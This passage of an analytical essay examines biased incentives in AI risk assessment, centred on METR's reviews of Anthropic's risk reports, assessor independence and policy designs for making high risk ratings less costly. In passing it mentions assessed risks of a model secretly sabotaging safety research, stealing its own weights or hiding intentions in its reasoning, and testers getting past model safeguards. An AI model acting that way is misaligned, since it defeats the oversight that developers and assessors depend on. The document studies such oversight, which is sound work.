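The most detailed public record of outside assessment comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and its reviews show what an outside assessor can find and how much that assessor depends on the company for information.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might secretly undermine safety research, steal its own weights or otherwise act against its developer. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. During the review, it asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence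 that its answer might be wrong and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. That person's account broadly matched the company's.

Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace an entry-level researcher, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, three of them thought the model was likely to reach that level within three months if it had better tools, and two thought it already had. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

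METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly gave the reassuring answer. Anthropic also titled the survey as a test for ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3, and told staff that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The most reassuring answer was a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got the best possible result, although few people would say that a 40% chance rules something out.

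This is one of the clearest examples of uneven checking at an AI developer. It doesn't show that Anthropic wanted a low rating, and the five employees may have misunderstood the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and by the fact that people had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. In the earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR likewise wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks. Evidence from public use isn't available before a release, when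 a high rating would be most expensive.

By November, METR was disagreeing with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

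An estimate just below a threshold fits the reporting model, but a single estimate can't show bunching. Anthropic thought its figure was more likely to be too high than too low. It also wrote down its doubts in a document it gave to METR, which would be odd if it wanted to hide a higher estimate. But readers of the public version couldn't tell 1.97 from 1.3, and that difference matters a great deal when the threshold is 2.

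Anthropic has gradually given METR more access and given up some control over what it publishes:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and one employee interview | Checked the review for confidential information and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto the review; METR reworded one minor point |
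| May 2026 | A confidential supplement, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups | Could redact or veto the review; did neither |
| October 2026 | Only the internal version of the Risk Report | Could redact or veto the review; did neither |
| November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive other confidential data | Could redact confidential information; METR could disclose whether this affected its findings |

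The October 2026 review still used the old terms because METR had agreed to the review before the terms changed, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews. But a reviewer who expects a veto may soften a criticism in advance. METR's blunt verdict on the survey suggests this effect was not very strong.

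### Why impartial assessors are scarce

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that this had begun with a team from METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

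Karnofsky considers impartial reviewers hard to find, and METR's position illustrates the difficulty. According to the METR "About" page, it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. That makes it more independent than an ordinary auditor. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, and it can't do its work unless they give it access. METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, acknowledged such conflicting incentives. The people best able to judge a frontier model can usually earn far more by helping to build one, and Barnes noted that soaring pay at AI companies makes it hard to recruit staff.

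In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. The criticism of METR's powers is stronger than that of its judgement, because METR has repeatedly contradicted Anthropic on important points in its reviews but can't stop a release or demand a document.

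Working inside the company could make the social problem worse. Amodei compared the arrangement to that of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. After the 2008 crisis, a review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. Unlike METR's staff, those supervisors had a public employer and legal powers.

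Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. In December 2025, Accenture set up a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, so it is debatable whether Accenture meets the spirit of that rule. Accenture doesn't need this income to survive, but the group's managers would not welcome a damaging report about Anthropic.

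Government testers avoid some of these problems. The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute doesn't need fees from developers. It got past the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex much faster than other testers did. It also published its own test of Astra's hacking ability, but on 1 December, about three months after Astra's release. British law doesn't require developers to give the institute access before a release, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

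### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who know where the problems are. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

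OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

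Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right, because they would need to see the rule and what the researchers shared. A company has to protect its secrets, and someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the break-in, so OpenAI did not stop the investigation from becoming public.

The dismissals could weaken later assessments even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who isn't sure what he may tell an outsider now has a strong reason to say less. Suppose ten employees know about a flawed test and each would normally have a 20% chance of mentioning it to the assessor, which gives the assessor an 89% chance of hearing about it. If each employee's chance falls to 5%, the assessor's falls to 40%. The company could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, what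 staff may share, and by letting someone outside the management chain decide disputed cases. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

### Could the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient assessor, so assessors would not win business by being lenient. Suppose three organisations are qualified to test a model for biological risks, and their chances of detecting a dangerous ability are 90%, 60% and 30%. A developer that wanted a low rating would hire the third. A random draw would raise the average chance of detection from 30% to 60%, so even a short list of assessors would help.

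The list of assessors has to be drawn up before the model exists. The EU code suggests a public call of 20 business days as one way to look for evaluators. That alone takes four weeks, about as long as OpenAI took from its first announcement about Astra to the release. Assessors also need time to learn how a company's systems work. METR's first review of Anthropic lasted from 20 August to 28 October 2025.

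Regulators could deal with both problems by assigning each developer an assessor for two years at a time. The assessor would complete the security checks once and be ready when a new model arrived. However, the assessor's staff would have longer to become friendly with the developer's staff, and they would learn secrets from several competing companies if they moved on after each term. Developers may be willing to accept this, since METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part.

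Someone also needs the power to require access. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. A signatory of the White House accord that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the accord. The EU's AI Office is better placed to assign auditors by lottery because it enforces binding law, but the current code lets developers choose their own.

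Pooled fees are easier to arrange. If the six signatories each paid $5 million a year into a fund, it could spend $30 million a year on assessments, and no assessor would lose income by angering one company. The companies must not control the fund together, because they share an interest in lenient assessments. The fees would have to be high enough to pay for thorough testing and for salaries that compete with developers'. A central fund can't replace early access to models or free computing power, which matter more to METR than fees do.

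Pooling fees might do less to correct an assessor who is sincerely biased. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, having a client influenced people's judgement more than how they were paid did. This suggests that random assignment, which weakens the relationship with the client, matters more than pooling, although the Gujarat experiment can't confirm this.

**Repeat testing** suits measurements of what a model can do. The developer can preserve the exact version that the first assessor tested, and a second organisation can repeat a random fifth of the tests. An assessor who distorted five results would face a 67% chance of having at least one of those tests repeated. The repeat tests don't have to delay a release. In Gujarat, they took place after the auditor's visit and still changed what auditors reported.

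A difference between two AI assessors' results is harder to interpret than a difference between two pollution readings. The UK institute's testers found a weakness much faster than others because they were more skilled, not because the others were biased. A bonus for matching a second assessor's result would also be risky if both used the same inadequate method. Nobody can take a second measurement of the chance that terrorists will misuse a model or that the model is hiding its aims. Paying assessors for accuracy could even draw them away from those questions, because they would earn more by concentrating on repeatable tests.

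## Loosening the link between a high rating and its cost

Impartial assessors are scarce, and nobody can measure some of the worst risks a second time. A company can also protect its estimates from bias by making a high estimate less burdensome. Anthropic tried this in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

### Anthropic's case against its own promise

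In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky argues that this promise had become harmful because, at the next thresholds, a high rating would have meant a pause of perhaps years while competitors continued and the public gained little. He felt this prospect put pressure on Anthropic's assessments, and he expected it to be easier to report a risk honestly if doing so didn't trigger such a pause.

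Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but commits the company only to a milder set.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
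| Replacing the scarce experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | The same argument, but for well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
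| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, models with dangerous goals, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one it has to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets the recommended standard, and why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals that it calls ambitious but achievable.

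A high rating for automated research can still commit Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. If it has a model past that threshold, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Whether it has to delay therefore depends on its estimate of its competitors, and it can avoid a delay by concluding that one of them is close behind and poorly protected. The redesign has moved some of the pressure from the rating to that estimate.

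### Would a high rating have forced a useless pause?

The old policy was voluntary, and Anthropic could change it, as it eventually did. It also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund explain covered only an extreme emergency in 2023, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any competitor passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and promised that it would then invest significantly in arguing for government action. So after a high rating, Anthropic would have had to choose between pausing and publicly invoking the clause.

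Still, many people inside and outside the company thought the pause was binding. One critic of the redesign recalls Anthropic employees saying so more than a dozen times. That belief was enough to put pressure on an assessor, regardless of what the footnote allowed.

The claim that a pause would have done little good is harder to assess. Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He argues that a company that paused then would look alarmist and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund think a pause could instead have been a credible warning that prompted governments to act.

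Karnofsky also predicted in February that no frontier company would slow its development significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, and Amodei disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Both companies remain among the leaders. But these slowdowns were short or partial, and OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, so they are weak evidence on whether a company could survive a pause of several years.

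In February, Karnofsky compared a pause of years with no pause at all, and mostly passed over the option of slowing down. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A rule that required a delay of weeks or months would have put less pressure on the ratings than one that seemed to require years.

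Karnofsky's best-supported premise is that the cost of a high rating put pressure on the assessments. He reports this from experience, and the German banks behaved similarly. But this premise alone doesn't justify removing the penalty, because Anthropic could have kept the penalty and had someone other than the chief executive decide the rating.

### What the promise was worth

Williams and Freund's main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a dangerous model. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public criticism and perhaps regulators' attention. They think Anthropic would face less of a reaction if it called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and defended the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. They still came to view the redesign fairly positively, partly because they had never thought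 a pause was likely.

The disagreement depends on how likely staff are to rate a dangerous model honestly, and how likely the company is to hold the model back if they do. Suppose that under the old rule, staff rated dangerous models honestly half the time and the company held back 20% of those models. The policy would then have stopped 10% of dangerous models. If staff are honest 90% of the time under the new rule, but the company holds back only 10% of those models, the policy stops 9%. The more honest reports would make almost no difference unless governments or customers read them and acted.

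Critics on the forums where Karnofsky defended the change were angrier. Some said people had chosen careers because of Anthropic's promise to pause, and that the company had broken it just as it began to matter. Others objected that he treated the lack of political support for slowing AI as fixed, when Anthropic could have helped build that support. One commenter was astonished that the others had not mentioned the leaders' financial interest in the company.

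Karnofsky replied that he had always expected safety frameworks to work mainly by preparing the way for regulation, and that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on the promise. He thought waiting until the last moment to drop it would have sent a worse signal to other companies. He also argued that even if the promise had lost force, staff will still work hard towards a public goal if missing it would count against them in performance reviews, annoy the company's leaders and embarrass the company.

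The Roadmap gives his argument some support. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence it could do this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026. Another goal was much easier, since it only required Anthropic to launch some security research projects. Anthropic set both goals and decided whether it had met them, as Williams and Freund object.

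### Have the Risk Reports become franker?

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" between its first and second Risk Reports. It also revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons upward, after finding an eleven-month gap in its filters. Publishing this was embarrassing, and under the old policy it could also have meant admitting that the company had fallen below a required standard.

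In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) liked that Anthropic assessed both its absolute and its marginal risk, but found that the company several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. A company can be open about its doubts without letting them affect its risk rating.

In August, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the automated-research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

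This is the best evidence for the redesign. Anthropic gave itself the kind of rating Karnofsky had worried about, less than nine months after it removed the penalty. But there are other explanations:

- The models had become much better at research since February, so an assessor under the old rule might also have had to concede.
- METR had written five days earlier that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, which made a denial harder to defend. It also means that the announcement may have come about four months late.
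- A company can face legal claims from investors if it misleads them in a prospectus. In the reporting model, this raises the penalty for distortion at the same time as the cost of a high rating falls.

Outsiders can't easily check the timing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

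Cotra also estimates that AI would have to make researchers perhaps ten times as fast to double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and gets harder as easy improvements run out. The estimate is very uncertain, but it implies that a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled the rate of progress, which is what Anthropic's threshold concerns.

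Higher ratings alone can't show that Anthropic has become franker, since the danger may have grown. A better test would compare Anthropic's ratings with an outside reviewer's, as Behn and colleagues compared German banks' estimates with later defaults. If the redesign worked, the gap should have narrowed most for automated research, where a high rating could previously have led to a pause, and changed little for known biological weapons, where Anthropic already had safeguards in place. METR's reviews could supply part of this comparison, but METR gained much more access during 2026, so it may now find faults it would have missed before.

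### Capital floors and a fixed wait

Banking regulators limited what a bank can gain from a low risk estimate, while keeping the consequence of a high one. Under the Basel III standards completed in 2017, a bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. In the earlier example, a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital under the standard weight and €5.2 million under the bank's model. If all the bank's loans were like this one, the floor would raise the requirement to €5.8 million, and lowering the estimates further would not reduce it.

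The EU is phasing in its floor, which began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions after that. At 55%, the bank in the example would need only €4.4 million, so the floor would not yet affect it. Under a stricter US rule from the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, large banks that use their own models must also meet the standard requirement in full. However, a floor makes the safest loans more expensive than their risk justifies, which can push banks towards riskier ones.

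An AI developer could apply a minimum set of safeguards to every frontier model, whatever its rating. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections works roughly this way for known chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic has also adopted a minimum delay. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. The wait doesn't depend on how dangerous the model seems, so a low risk rating can't shorten it, although a finding that the model doesn't advance the frontier could. Häggström calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. If it took six more generations of Claude for self-improving AI to become extremely powerful, the waits would total only 12 weeks. He is probably right that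 this is too short to make much difference to safety, but even a longer wait of the same kind would give the company little reason to underrate risk.

### Smaller steps, public money and common rules

The reporting model gives a rough comparison of these designs. Crossing a 10% threshold still costs $500 million, and the penalty for distorting an estimate is unchanged.

| Design | What a low estimate saves | Beliefs an assessor would hide |
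|---|---|---|
| One expensive step at 10% | $500m | 10% to 32.4% |
| $300m of the safeguards apply to every model | $200m | 10% to 24.1% |
| Government pays half the cost | $250m | 10% to 25.8% |
| Five steps of $100m, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% | $100m at each step | 10% to 20%, 30% to 40%, and so on |
| Safeguards required unless the risk is below 5% | $500m | 5% to 27.4% |
| No required safeguards, but an alarming report costs $20m in lost business | $20m | 10% to 14.5% |

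Removing the requirement narrows the range most, but an honest high estimate no longer leads to any protection. Among the designs that keep the full set of safeguards, the floor narrows the range most with these figures, though only because it covers more than half the cost.

Graduated safeguards have a mixed effect. With five small steps, assessors would understate their beliefs across a total of 50 percentage points of the possible range, more than twice as much as with one large step. But no estimate would be more than 10 points too low, and an assessor who believed the risk was 25% would report it and adopt the first safeguard instead of hiding the risk and adopting none. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, although it removed a lower threshold in February 2026.

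A rule that requires safeguards unless the company can rule out the danger lowers the range of risk estimates that assessors have a reason to understate, but doesn't narrow it. An assessor who believed the risk was 30% would understate it under the ordinary rule but report it under the stricter one, while an assessor who believed it was 7% would gain a reason to understate it. This is an improvement if accurate reporting matters more for higher estimates, though the company has to pay for safeguards on models that are probably harmless. The rule may also make distortion harder, because staff have to produce evidence of safety rather than point to a lack of evidence of danger.

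Public money would make much difference only if it covered a large share of the cost, since the government would need to pay three quarters of it to halve the hidden range. The case is stronger for practical help with the most demanding security measures, which RAND thought would probably require the national security community's involvement anyway. Neither money nor expertise would compensate a company for the time it lost while its competitors kept training.

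Rules that bind every competitor could remove that loss. Suppose $400 million of the $500 million is business that competitors would take during a halt. If one company's high rating halted the whole industry, the rating would cost that company only $100 million, and the hidden range would shrink to 10 points. A company that had fallen behind might then overstate its own risk to stop the leaders.

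If each company instead had to stop only when its own model was rated dangerous, the pressure to report a low estimate could be as strong as before, because a company that did so could take customers from competitors that had halted. Common rules of this kind therefore need the same assessors to rate every company's models.

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and create a way to control the overall pace of progress. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic had not pushed for regulation as hard as its own reasoning implied it should. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15,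 2027* (2026). An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a high rating would still put American developers at some competitive disadvantage.
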